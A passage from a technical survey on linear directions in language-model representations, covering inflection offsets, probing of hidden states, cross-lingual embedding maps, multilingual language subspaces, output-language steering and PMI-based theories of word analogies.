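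The vector raises the correct word's rank but is rarely strong or accurate enough to make the model produce it. This may be partly because a vector from one prompt probably includes features specific to that prompt, just as the offset of one word pair includes features specific to those words. Averaging over many verbs might remove these features. The procedure also deletes the normal output of several layers, and the results were compared with the unaltered model. Putting random vectors in the same layers would show how much of the rise in rank comes from the deletion.

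The finding may also depend on the model and the inflection. In GPT-J, the past-tense vector had a weaker effect. With noun plurals, GPT2-Medium switched from the base word to the answer only some of the time, although plurals do very well in tests of word vectors. Merullo and colleagues did not test comparatives or superlatives.

### Building an inflected word from its base form

A more direct test is to build the vector of an inflected word and see whether the model treats it as that word. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) did this to shrink the vocabularies of language models, which have many entries for forms such as *walk*, *walks* and *walked*. For each inflection, they computed the mean offset between the input embeddings of single-token pairs and added it to the embedding of a base form. They placed the result in a prompt that repeats the same item four times and let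 the model continue the list. They counted a success if the continuation was the intended form, such as *easiest*.

They ran the test on the composed embedding itself and again on the hidden states of the first ten layers, where a match in any one layer was enough. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Inflection | Single-token words | Embedding (%) | Any of ten layers (%) | Words of several tokens | Embedding (%) | Any of ten layers (%) |
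|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 30 | 40 | 83 | about 400 | 3 | 36 |
| Superlative | 31 | 71 | 94 | about 400 | 5 | 29 |
| Noun plural | about 800 | 92 | 96 | about 3,400 | 30 | 56 |
| Past tense | about 600 | 71 | 81 | about 2,900 | 9 | 29 |
| *-ing* form | about 200 | 83 | 93 | about 3,200 | 17 | 34 |
| All derivations | 51 | 31 | 45 | about 31,400 | 0 | 3 |

At the embedding, comparatives do much worse than superlatives, but the difference is about ten words. After the early layers process the vector, both are close to the other inflections. The scores for single-token words are probably somewhat too high, because the mean offset used to build each word includes that word's own offset. With 30 words the effect should be small, but a leave-one-out test would have avoided it.

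Multi-token words avoid that problem because none of them contributed to the mean. They are also a harder test, since the model never received such a word as one vector during training, and most of them are rarer. The success rate of 29% to 36% on these words is good evidence that the offsets generalise to some extent, but it also shows that an offset estimated from common adjectives often fails on less common ones.

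Reif and colleagues repeated the test in four other languages, using models whose vocabularies cover those languages better. The table gives the percentage scores at the embedding, first for single-token words and then for multi-token words.

| Language | Nouns | Adjectives | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89 / 35 | 56 / 4 | 76 / 16 |
| Spanish | 76 / 46 | 79 / 60 | 67 / 35 |
| Arabic | 77 / 14 | 69 / 23 | 41 / 14 |
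| Russian | 63 / 21 | 100 / 89 | 83 / 30 |
| German | no suitable pairs | 21 / 7 | 82 / 36 |

Spanish and Russian adjectives do far better than English ones, especially when they consist of several tokens, so richer inflection is not in itself an obstacle. But adjectives in these languages also change for gender, number or case, so their scores don't measure comparison alone. Some of the Russian samples are tiny, with 6 single-token verbs and 50 adjectives. The German and Russian results come from the same model, EuroLLM 9B, so a difference between models can't explain the difference between their adjectives.

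### Reading inflection from hidden states

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani trained classifiers to identify a word's inflection from its hidden state in an ordinary sentence, across 25 models and six languages. In English, a linear classifier was about 90 to 100% accurate at nearly every layer. In Turkish, which has far more word forms, accuracy was about 80 to 90%. Identifying the word regardless of its form became harder in deeper layers, and in Turkish the accuracy fell from 95% in the early layers to 25% in the last ones.

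To check for memorisation, Li and Subramani gave every distinct word form a random label and trained the same kind of classifier on those labels. Accuracy was 40 to 60 percentage points higher on the real inflections than on the random labels. This gap was larger for the linear classifier than for a small neural network, so the network's extra flexibility mostly helped it memorise.

Comparatives and superlatives were among the categories with the most errors. Accuracy closely followed frequency, and both are rarer in running text than singular nouns or base forms. A classifier can therefore have an overall accuracy above 90% and still do poorly on comparatives. The errors could mean that models represent comparison less clearly, but they could also result from the classifier having too few training examples.

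Li and Subramani also added the difference between two class averages to hidden states, for example to turn *jumped* into an *-ing* form. In most models this reliably changed the category that the classifier assigned, but they did not examine the text the models then produced. A linear classifier is almost certain to respond this way, because if it ranks the two averages correctly, moving from one towards the other must raise its score for the second. They describe adding 5 times the difference as moderate, but adding it once already moves one average exactly onto the other. The experiment therefore adds little to what the classifier's accuracy had already shown.

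Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, used a stricter test for tense. They asked a model whether a sentence was in the past, present or future, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then tested whether a linear probe could reproduce those probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence without the question. They consider this more reliable than the derivative method, which they call crude. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's probabilities were very close to the model's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.02 on new sentences, compared with about 0.23 in Gemma 2 2B. One model can therefore encode tense more linearly than another, even when both answer questions about it. This is only indirect evidence about verb endings, because other words in a sentence, such as *yesterday*, also reveal its tense.

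Hidden states can also encode the same ending in more than one way. Feucht and colleagues found that *coding* − *code* + *dance* gives *dancing* when computed with the attention heads that copy exact tokens. Noun plurals worked both with these heads and with the heads that copy meanings, but the verb ending *-s* worked only with the token-copying heads. They suggest this is because a plural noun differs in meaning from its singular, whereas the verb *searches* differs from *search* mostly because of grammatical agreement. For comparatives and superlatives, neither group of heads had a special advantage.

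### Whether one direction is enough

The vocabulary of Reif and colleagues shows what a perfectly constant offset would require. They score an inflected word as the score of its base form plus the score of one vector t that is the same for every word. For single-token superlatives, this gives

log [P(best) / P(good)] = log [P(fewest) / P(few)] = h · t

A model would be worse at predicting text if the unembedding offsets from base form to superlative were exactly parallel for all adjectives. If the offsets were identical, the odds of the superlative over the base form in any given context would be the same for every adjective. But after "one of the", *best* is much more common than *good*, while *few* is much more common than *fewest*. To predict both correctly, a model needs a hidden state whose dot product is positive with the offset from *good* to *best* and negative with the offset from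 *few* to *fewest*. This is impossible if the two offsets are positive multiples of one direction.

A shared direction can still be a good approximation. Reif and colleagues trained the transformation vectors further, keeping everything else in the models fixed, and then removed up to 10% of the vocabulary with little loss on standard tasks. Irregular spelling seems to matter less than one might expect, since a single vector raised regular and irregular past tenses about equally in GPT2-Medium. However, words with the same ending do not always share a direction, as the nouns and verbs in *-s* show.

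The same reasoning partly answers whether comparatives and superlatives share a direction. After "not much", *better* is more common than *good*, and *good* is more common than *best*. The offsets from *good* to *better* and from *good* to *best* must therefore point in different directions in the unembeddings of any model that predicts this, though the directions can still be very similar. In the toy space, the comparative offset (3, 1) and the superlative offset (2, 4) have a cosine of 0.71, but the hidden state (1, −1) raises the log-odds of *easier* over *easy* by 2 and lowers those of *easiest* over *easy* by 2.

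In a real model, the overlap between the comparative and superlative offsets is best judged against a cosine of about 0.5 rather than zero. Both offsets start from the same base forms, which can by itself produce a cosine of that size, as in the comparison of metaphors. Only a clearly higher value would show that comparatives and superlatives lie closer to each other than to the base forms.

Applying the linear map for comparatives to superlative questions, as in the experiment of Christ and colleagues, doesn't require measuring angles. But *vaster* and *vastest* may begin with the same token, so such a test would have to score whole words rather than just the first token.

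## Translation as a map between languages and as a direction within one model

Two findings about translation are easy to confuse. One concerns embeddings trained separately for each language, such as a set of English word vectors and a set of French ones, and the other concerns a single model trained on many languages.

Separately trained embeddings have unrelated coordinates, so an offset from *king* to *roi* would be meaningless and translation needs a linear map from one space to the other. A multilingual model puts both words in the same space, so the offset is meaningful and translation could be close to adding one vector. This is a much stronger claim than saying a linear map exists, because a map can exist even when the offsets between translated words point in all directions.

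### Learning a map from a dictionary

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained CBOW vectors separately on English, Spanish and Czech text, with 84 to 575 million words per language. They translated the 5,000 most frequent source-language words with Google Translate and used these pairs to fit, by least squares, a matrix that maps source vectors to target vectors. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by the matrix and chose the target-language word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. They tested the method on the next 1,000 most frequent words. They removed all words with capital letters because names are often spelled the same in both languages.

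They compared the map with two baselines. One chose the word with the most similar spelling, and the other compared words by how often they occur near the words in the dictionary. The table gives the percentage of correct translations.

| Direction | Similar spelling | Co-occurrence counts | Linear map, first choice | Linear map, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 13 | 19 | 33 | 51 |
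| Spanish to English | 18 | 20 | 35 | 52 |
| English to Czech | 5 | 9 | 27 | 47 |
| Czech to English | 7 | 11 | 23 | 42 |

Training on more text, several billion words of news, raised English-to-Spanish accuracy to 53% for the first choice and 75% for the top five. The paper's headline figure of almost 90% in the top five applies only to the 54% of test words whose prediction had a cosine of at least 0.6 with some Spanish word. Between English and Vietnamese, the first choice was right 10% of the time in one direction and 24% in the other.

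These scores somewhat understate the quality of the map, because only the exact dictionary entry counted as correct. For example, the map translated *prayers* as *oraciones*, but the dictionary had *rezo*. The dictionary also contained errors, such as listing the Czech word for cider (*mošt*) as the translation of *must*.

The map worked best when the source vectors had two to four times as many entries as the target vectors, for example 800 for English and 200 for Spanish. It was not a rotation. Later work mostly used source and target vectors with the same number of entries and a more restricted kind of map.

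### The best orthogonal map

An orthogonal matrix is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It preserves lengths and angles, so the relations between English words stay the same when their vectors are mapped into the French space. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, credit earlier studies with showing that restricting the map to an orthogonal matrix improves translation. This restricted problem has an exact solution.

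We want the orthogonal W that minimises the total squared error. Because W does not change the length of xᵢ,

Σ |W xᵢ − yᵢ|² = Σ |xᵢ|² + Σ |yᵢ|² − 2 Σ yᵢ · (W xᵢ)

Only the last sum depends on W, so the best W makes that sum as large as possible. Put the English vectors in the columns of X and their French counterparts in the columns of Y, and compute the singular value decomposition Y Xᵀ = U S Vᵀ. If we write Z for UᵀWV, the sum becomes

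Σ yᵢ · (W xᵢ) = Σ sₖ Zₖₖ

where the sₖ are the singular values and the Zₖₖ are the diagonal entries of Z. The singular values are never negative. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry is 1. Z is then the identity matrix, and

W = U Vᵀ

Suppose *cat* is at (2, 0) and *dog* at (0, 1), while in a separately trained French space *chat* is at (0, 3) and *chien* at (−1, 0). Then Y Xᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (6, 0), with singular values 6 and 1. Setting both singular values to 1 gives a 90-degree rotation with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This rotation maps *dog* exactly to *chien*, but it maps *cat* to (0, 2), which has the same direction as *chat* but is shorter. An unrestricted matrix would fit both pairs exactly.

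A good fit is stronger evidence when the matrix is orthogonal, because an orthogonal matrix is more constrained. In 300 dimensions, it has 44,850 free parameters, about half as many as an unrestricted matrix, and it can't stretch the space to fit randomly matched words. If two English words have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their predicted translations must also have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

### Finding the map without a dictionary

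Conneau and colleagues found such a map without any word pairs. They used 300-dimensional vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia with fastText, a version of skip-gram that also uses parts of words. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small neural network, the discriminator, to tell whether a vector is a mapped English word or a real French word. At the same time, adjust W to make the discriminator's guesses wrong, while keeping W close to orthogonal. If the discriminator can't do better than chance, the two clouds of points have roughly the same shape and position.
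2. Use W to translate frequent words, and keep only the pairs in which each word is the other's best match. Treat these pairs as a dictionary and compute W again with the formula above.
3. Translate with a measure of similarity that corrects for hubs, which are words that lie close to a great many others and so turn up as wrong answers.

The corrected similarity is twice the cosine between the two words, minus each word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.60 with the mapped word and an average of 0.55 with its neighbours, while the right translation has a cosine of 0.55 and an average of 0.35. The mapped word's own average is the same for both candidates, so we can ignore it. The hub then scores 1.20 − 0.55 = 0.65, below the right translation's 1.10 − 0.35 = 0.75.

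The test used 1,500 words per language pair and 200,000 possible answers. These are the percentages of English words whose first-choice translation was correct:

| Method | Spanish | French | German | Russian | Chinese | Esperanto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of 5,000 words, plain cosine | 77 | 75 | 68 | 47 | 41 | 22 |
| Dictionary of 5,000 words, hub correction | 81 | 81 | 74 | 52 | 43 | 29 |
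| No dictionary, first step and hub correction | 76 | 78 | 70 | 37 | 23 | 19 |
| No dictionary, all three steps | 82 | 82 | 74 | 44 | 33 | 28 |

For Spanish, French and German, the method without a dictionary did as well as the one with a dictionary. It could only work if the English and French vectors were already arranged similarly, so its success is better evidence of shared structure than a map fitted to known pairs. For Russian and Chinese, the dictionary still helped by 8 to 10 points.

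The arrangement also reflects the training text. In a separate English-to-Italian test with a dictionary, accuracy was 45% with older vectors trained on general web pages and 64% with the Wikipedia vectors. Conneau and colleagues attribute only about two points of that gain to the newer embedding method. They suggest that words co-occur in similar ways across Wikipedias in different languages, so part of the similarity may come from encyclopedias covering the same subjects.

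*A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024) notes that the MUSE test dictionaries include wrong translations because they were compiled automatically. Small differences between methods on these dictionaries therefore deserve little weight.

### Distant languages

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the method of Conneau and colleagues on languages that the original study had left out. They tried both the dictionary-free version and one that used an easily built dictionary of all words spelled the same in both languages. They also measured how much the languages' arrangements of words differed by linking neighbouring words into small graphs and comparing the graphs' eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise a graph's overall shape. Identical graphs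 have a difference of 0.

| English to | No dictionary (%) | Identically spelled words as dictionary (%) | Difference between graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.1 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.1 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.3 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.6 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.3 |

Without a dictionary, the method failed completely for Greek, Estonian and Finnish. A Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words also gave 0%, so too little text was not the reason. The method reached 30% between Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related.

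A linear map between English and Finnish does exist. One found by starting from identically spelled words translated 28% of the words correctly, out of a very large vocabulary. In about one run in ten, the dictionary-free method also did as well on the three languages it had failed on as it did on Turkish. The near-zero scores are therefore mostly due to a failure to find the map. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) also describes the search as getting stuck on poor solutions for distant pairs. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) reached 14 to 56% between English and four distant languages, including Japanese, by reducing the number of dimensions in stages during the search. Earlier methods had scored 0% on English and Japanese.

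Still, 28% for Finnish is far below 83% for Spanish. Some of the gap may come from the crude dictionary, but some probably reflects a real difference in structure. Even for English and German, Søgaard and colleagues found that the ten most frequent English nouns and their translations had different patterns of nearest neighbours. Orthogonal maps preserve these patterns, so none can align the two languages exactly.

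### Language averages in a multilingual model

In a multilingual model, one can subtract an English vector directly from a French vector. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied XLM-R, a model trained to fill in missing tokens in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they collected 262,000 hidden states per layer, averaged them, and found the directions around that average in which the states varied most. The average and these directions define the language's affine subspace, which need not pass through the origin. The median subspace had 335 of the model's 768 dimensions.

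To test whether a subspace contained what the model needed, they projected the hidden states onto it. Projecting French states onto the French subspace, for example, would remove everything outside that subspace. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

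- When Chang and colleagues projected a language onto its own subspace, perplexity generally rose only a little, although they had removed more than half of the dimensions.
- When they used another language's subspace, perplexity rose sharply.
- When they first moved the other subspace to the average of the language being tested, perplexity in the middle layers was only moderately higher than with the language's own subspace.

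So the languages' subspaces in the middle layers differ mainly in where they are centred. Chang and colleagues also compared the subspaces' shapes directly, and found that in layer 8 the difference between Spanish and Chinese was about as large as the difference made by rotating a subspace by two degrees.

We would expect this arrangement if translation amounted to adding a vector, but it isn't enough to show that translation works that way. Two languages can fill the same subspace around their averages while placing *king* and *roi* in quite different parts of it. The study found some evidence against such a mismatch, because nouns, verbs and adjectives from many languages separated along the same directions. But part of speech is a coarse property, and the study did not measure the offsets between individual words and their translations.

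García Gilabert, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data*, trained three models only on translations between Catalan and eight other languages. After they subtracted the language averages, the languages' subspaces grew more similar towards the later layers, but the distance between them rose by about 23% in the last layer. An intervention in a middle layer may therefore work differently from one at the end, where the model has to produce a word in a particular language.

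### How many dimensions language takes up

The averages of two languages differ along a line, those of three languages differ within a plane, and in general the differences between L averages fit into L − 1 dimensions. The differences between all 88 language averages in XLM-R therefore fit into 87 dimensions. The 335 dimensions in XLM-R describe how text varies within one language, rather than language identity.

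One direction can be enough to tell two languages apart. Myntti and colleagues described text embeddings using 32 components. In the model multilingual-e5-large-instruct, one component differed much more between English sentences and their French translations than the other 31 did. EmbeddingGemma had no such component and was also worse at matching the translations. The correlation that Myntti and colleagues found for Greek, between how concentrated the difference was and the matching score, also appeared for the other nine languages, ranging from 0.80 for French to 0.95 for Finnish.

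That result partly depends on using 32 components, since with many more the peak disappeared or the method failed to find a solution. A peak means that an English sentence and its French translation differ less along the other components, which may still contain information about language.

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach of Park and colleagues to four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It estimated a direction for each of the 28 language pairs from the unembeddings of single-token translations. For most language pairs, word pairs left out of the estimate projected further along this direction than random word pairs did, although the signal was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

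But if each language had one average vector, seven offsets would determine all 28, so the 28 directions would span at most seven dimensions. For example, the offset from French to Spanish would equal the offset from English to Spanish minus the offset from English to French. This would hold only approximately in Marinov and colleagues' data, because they used a different word list for each pair.

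Under the causal inner product, most pairs of directions that shared no language were nearly perpendicular. As with the 27 transformations of Park and colleagues, this is weak evidence, because the rescaling makes most unrelated offsets nearly perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge this and focus on the exceptions, which followed the similarity between languages. For example, the Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French text from Spanish text, though it was estimated from neither language. Some of the overlap may come from spelling, since directions involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, and German capitalises all its nouns.

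They also report that the four languages of a family form a simplex, which for four points is a tetrahedron. Any four points form one unless they lie in a single plane, so the shape alone is not informative. Two other findings are more interesting: related languages were closer together, and the tetrahedron was nearly perpendicular to the direction of the family as a whole. But the rescaling could again have produced the right angle, so that finding needs a shuffled control.

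In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove that the smallest number of dimensions an embedding space needs to meet three conditions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The conditions are that words have the same order of similarity in every language, that a word be closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning, and that no two words share a vector. Far fewer dimensions can therefore be enough for 7,000 languages than the thousands they would need if each language had a direction perpendicular to all the others.

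Their proof builds each word's vector from two separate parts, one for the concept and one for the language. If the two parts have equal length, the cosine between two words is the average of the cosine between their concepts and the cosine between their languages. Suppose the concepts *dog* and *cat* have a cosine of 0.8, and English and German have a cosine of 0.85:

| Words | Concept cosine | Language cosine | Cosine between the words |
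|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* and *Hund* | 1 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| *dog* and *cat* | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| *dog* and *Katze* | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.825 |

*Dog* is closest to *Hund*, as required. Any two languages must be more similar than any two concepts, so the language vectors have to lie close together, but far enough apart to be distinguished. The number of vectors that fit within these limits grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues prove that 30 extra dimensions suffice for 7,000 languages.

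In this construction, translation is exactly a constant offset, because changing the language part turns any word into its counterpart. The theorem shows that a model could represent languages this way using little extra space, but not that any trained model does. It also assumes that all languages express the same concepts. The paper's experiments, with small models trained on up to 100 languages, kept the number of dimensions fixed, so they did not measure how the space needed for language grows. In half of the training set-ups, the structure deteriorated as the number of languages rose. It was better preserved where the tested languages kept enough training text, so lack of space is probably not the main cause of the deterioration.

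In larger trained models, the difference between a text and its translation takes up many more dimensions than the language averages do. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. They built one subspace, of at most ten dimensions, from the eleven language averages. For a second subspace, they subtracted each problem's average over all languages and took the leading directions of what was left. They then calculated how much of the squared length of new translation differences lay in each subspace.

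On a second set of problems, the ten-dimensional subspaces captured 24 to 46% of the squared length at the layers where they captured least. On new problems from the set used for fitting, the second subspace captured 48% with 10 dimensions at one layer of Qwen2.5, 57% with 20 and 74% with 100, while a random 100-dimensional subspace captured 3%. However, in two of the four models, ten directions chosen only because hidden states vary a lot along them did better than the subspace of averages. Much of what these subspaces capture may therefore not be specific to language.

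The remaining 26% may not concern language either. A translated problem also has different wording and a different number of tokens, and the model may interpret it more or less accurately. To test for language directly, Punglia and colleagues removed the subspaces from the hidden states and trained new linear probes to identify the language. The new probes were still more than 99.7% accurate, even after the researchers removed 100 dimensions. When they removed the ten-dimensional subspace of averages, the accuracy of probes trained beforehand fell to 24 to 36% in three of the models, but this shows only that those probes had relied on the removed directions.

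This is compatible with the count of L − 1 dimensions. Removing ten dimensions makes the averages of eleven languages coincide only for the texts used to compute them, and Punglia and colleagues tested the probes on other problems, where the averages could differ in further directions. A few dimensions can be enough to tell languages apart, but the models also store the same information in many other places, so a language subspace estimated from one collection of texts should not be assumed to contain all of it.

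### Changing the language without translating

A shift can change the language of the output without producing the right word, as the four royal words from the last-layer example show. *King* is at (1, 1), *queen* at (3, 2), *roi* at (2, 4) and *reine* at (4, 5), so the language offset is (1, 3) for both pairs. If the final hidden state is (0, −1), the model gives *king* the highest probability.

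| Vector added to the hidden state | Score of *king* | Score of *queen* | Score of *roi* | Score of *reine* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −2 | −4 | −5 |
| (0.5, 1.5), parallel to the language offset | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| (−1, 2), perpendicular to the gender offset | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Both vectors make the model more likely to output French, but the one parallel to the language offset also changes the gender, turning *king* into *reine*. If the offsets vary from word to word, even a vector that doesn't change gender may produce the wrong French word.

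Chang and colleagues tested shifts between languages in XLM-R by adding the difference between two language averages to the hidden states of one layer at a time. When they also projected the hidden states onto the target language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens from the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, averaged over layers and language pairs. The share from the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. This is good evidence that the averages help control the output language. The 47% does not measure translation accuracy, however, because tokens in the target language's vocabulary counted even if they were wrong translations.

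Marinov and colleagues came closer to testing individual translations. Adding their language vectors generally raised the log-odds of a word's counterpart in the target language over the original word. Some increase follows from the word pairs' positive projections, as explained earlier for the 27 transformations. Marinov and colleagues also report that the vectors gave only limited control over the models' generated text, and that the effect depended heavily on the context and on how the tokenizer split the words.

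Punglia and colleagues tested whether weakening language information in the middle layers and strengthening it near the output would help models solve mathematics problems in many languages, as earlier work had suggested. They tried 37 versions of this intervention on Qwen2.5, changing the hidden states of the prompt but not those of the answer. They counted how often the answer was correct, how often it was in the language of the problem, and how often it was both.

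| Intervention | Correct (%) | In the right language (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 99.8 | 62.6 |
| Most correct answers: ten dimensions | 65.8 | 80.6 | 53.8 |
| Most answers that were both: one dimension | 64.5 | 99.3 | 64.2 |

The version with the most correct answers also made the model answer in the wrong language about a fifth of the time. Correctness alone would have made it look like an improvement. The one-dimensional version improved the combined score by 1.6 points, but Punglia and colleagues chose it from the 37 versions using the same problems they scored it on, so the gain may not hold on new problems.

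They produced a similar effect by changing only the prompt. When they kept each problem in its original language but wrote the worked examples and the answer cue in Chinese, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 3.4 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. The gain from the ten-dimensional intervention may therefore come from moving the model towards a language in which it solves problems more easily. When another model, GLM-Z1, was given English examples, an explicit instruction to answer in the original language prevented the switch. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 75%, and the share of answers in the right language from 95% to 97%.

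In these experiments, the model can reach the right number while answering in another language, so its computation is at least partly independent of its output language. But a number is nearly the same in every language, so getting it right doesn't test word choice. The three studies support the claim that an added vector can change the output language, but none of them measured how often it makes the model translate a given word correctly. Establishing translation would require counting how often *king* becomes *roi* rather than some other French word.

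## Why these directions arise and whether different models must share them

The training objectives of word2vec and language models do not reward parallel offsets, so most theories attribute them to the training text. If turning an adjective into its comparative changes the words around it in the same way for every adjective, a model that learns from surrounding words can represent the change with a single vector.

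### From neighbouring words to equal offsets

In a second paper from 2014, Levy and Goldberg worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling would learn if its vectors could fit the training text perfectly. Write w for the vector of a word, c for the vector of a word that occurs near it, and k for the number of random words per real neighbour. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, start from their result:

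w · c = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. Since p(w, c) = p(w) p(c | w), it also equals log [p(c | w) / p(c)]. If we subtract the equation for *easy* from the one for *easier*, both p(c) and log k cancel:

(easier − easy) · c = log [p(c | easier) / p(c | easy)]

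The offset therefore measures how much more or less probable each neighbour becomes when *easy* changes to *easier*. If changing *lucky* to *luckier* changes each neighbour's probability by the same ratio as changing *easy* to *easier* does, the two offsets have the same dot product with every neighbour's vector c. The offsets are then equal if the neighbours' vectors span the whole space.

Here are some invented counts of how often each adjective occurs near four other words.

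| Adjective | *than* | *very* | *exam* | *coin* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *easy* | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 1,000 |
| *easier* | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| *lucky* | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| *luckier* | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 100 |

*Than* makes up 10% of the words near *easy* and 40% of those near *easier*, and the percentages are the same for *lucky* and *luckier*. For both adjectives, *than* is four times as probable near the comparative as near the base form, *very* is a quarter as probable, and *exam* and *coin* are unchanged. The offsets from *easy* to *easier* and from *lucky* to *luckier* therefore both have a dot product of log 4 ≈ 1.39 with *than*, −1.39 with *very*, and 0 with *exam* and *coin*. The two offsets are equal even though *easy* and *lucky* appear near different words and *luckier* is much rarer than *easier*.

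If the counts for *luckier* were 20, 10, 10 and 60, the four ratios would be 2, ¼, 1 and 1.5 instead of 4, ¼, 1 and 1. If the offsets are the logarithms of the ratios, the cosine between them would fall from 1 to 0.92.

The rule also works in reverse, so equal offsets imply equal ratios. The creators of GloVe had conjectured this rule, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proved it for skip-gram vectors that reproduce the PMI values exactly.

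For translation, the rule requires a model that learns from both languages at once. The offsets from *king* to *roi* and from *queen* to *reine* are equal if the change of language multiplies each neighbouring word's probability by the same factor in both pairs. French articles break this condition, because *le* becomes much more probable next to *roi* and *la* next to *reine*. English words rarely occur near French ones, so many of the probabilities are close to zero, and a few extra occurrences change their logarithms a lot.

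### What the derivation assumes

Real word vectors have a few hundred entries, while a full table of PMI values has a column for every word in the vocabulary. The derivation doesn't explain why such short vectors should be good enough, or why the ratios should match.

Arora and colleagues (2016) modeled text with a topic vector that drifts around a sphere, where the words closest to the topic vector are the most likely to occur. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two of them is close to their PMI. They also used this even spread to argue that small violations of the ratio rule do little harm.

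Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from paraphrases instead. A word paraphrases a set of words if it makes the same neighbours probable as the whole set does. Suppose that *easier* paraphrases *easy* and *more* together. For every neighbour,

PMI of *easier* = PMI of *easy* + PMI of *more* + error

If *easier* paraphrases *easy* and *more*, and *luckier* paraphrases *lucky* and *more*, then the offsets from *easy* to *easier* and from *lucky* to *luckier* each equal the vector for *more* plus an error. For *easy* and *easier*, one part of the error measures how badly the paraphrase fits. The other two parts measure how far *easy* and *more* depend on each other, overall and near a given neighbouring word.

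The offsets are then equal whenever the errors are equal, even if the errors are large. This matters for comparatives. *Easy* and *more* are probably far from independent, because English speakers write *easier* instead of *more easy*. But they also write *luckier* instead of *more lucky*, so much of the error may cancel.

Ethayarajh and colleagues add a formula for distance. Under further assumptions, the squared distance between two words x and y satisfies

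λ |x − y|² = α − [PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)]

where λ and α are constants. If a relation has a constant offset, the bracketed quantity must be the same for all its pairs. The theories rest on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Theory that needs it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors spread evenly in all directions | Arora and colleagues | Measurements of word2vec vectors contradict it |
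| A word's two vectors, as a word and as a neighbour, are the same apart from scale | Arora and colleagues; Ethayarajh and colleagues, for distances | PMI tables from typical text have negative eigenvalues |
| Dot products reproduce PMI exactly | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Real vectors are too short |
| Sums of PMI columns remain sums after compression | Allen and Hospedales | True for a least-squares fit, but only assumed for word2vec |
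| Every word is equally likely to have itself as a neighbour | Ethayarajh and colleagues, for distances | Only roughly true in Wikipedia |

The second difficulty is that if each word had only one vector, the table of dot products could have no negative eigenvalues, because the dot product of a vector with itself is never negative. Allen and Hospedales raise this objection against Arora and colleagues, but it applies equally to the distance formula. It doesn't affect the proof of the ratio rule, because that proof allows a word's two vectors to differ.

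The distance formula also only weakly constrains the direction of the offsets. Allen and Hospedales point out that equal opposite sides don't guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore also require the four words to lie in one plane, but the words can still fail to form a parallelogram. Suppose *easy* is at (0, 0), *easier* at (3, 1), *lucky* at (1, 1) and *luckier* at (4, 0). Both offsets have length √10, and *easy* is as far from *lucky* as *easier* is from *luckier*, yet the offsets (3, 1) and (3, −1) point 37 degrees apart.

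In Wikipedia, the distances between skip-gram vectors followed the formula only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.50. Across 14 relations, retrieval was more accurate where the bracketed quantity varied less (a correlation of −0.70). Its variance was 1.2 for comparatives, with 87% accuracy, 2.7 for superlatives, with 76% accuracy, and 4.0 for countries and their currencies, with 9% accuracy.

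However, rarity could explain much of this pattern. The median comparative occurred near its base form 195 times and the median superlative 101 times, but the median currency occurred near its country only 19 times. Rare pairs give noisier estimates of the bracketed quantity and less accurate vectors.

### Words as combinations of attributes

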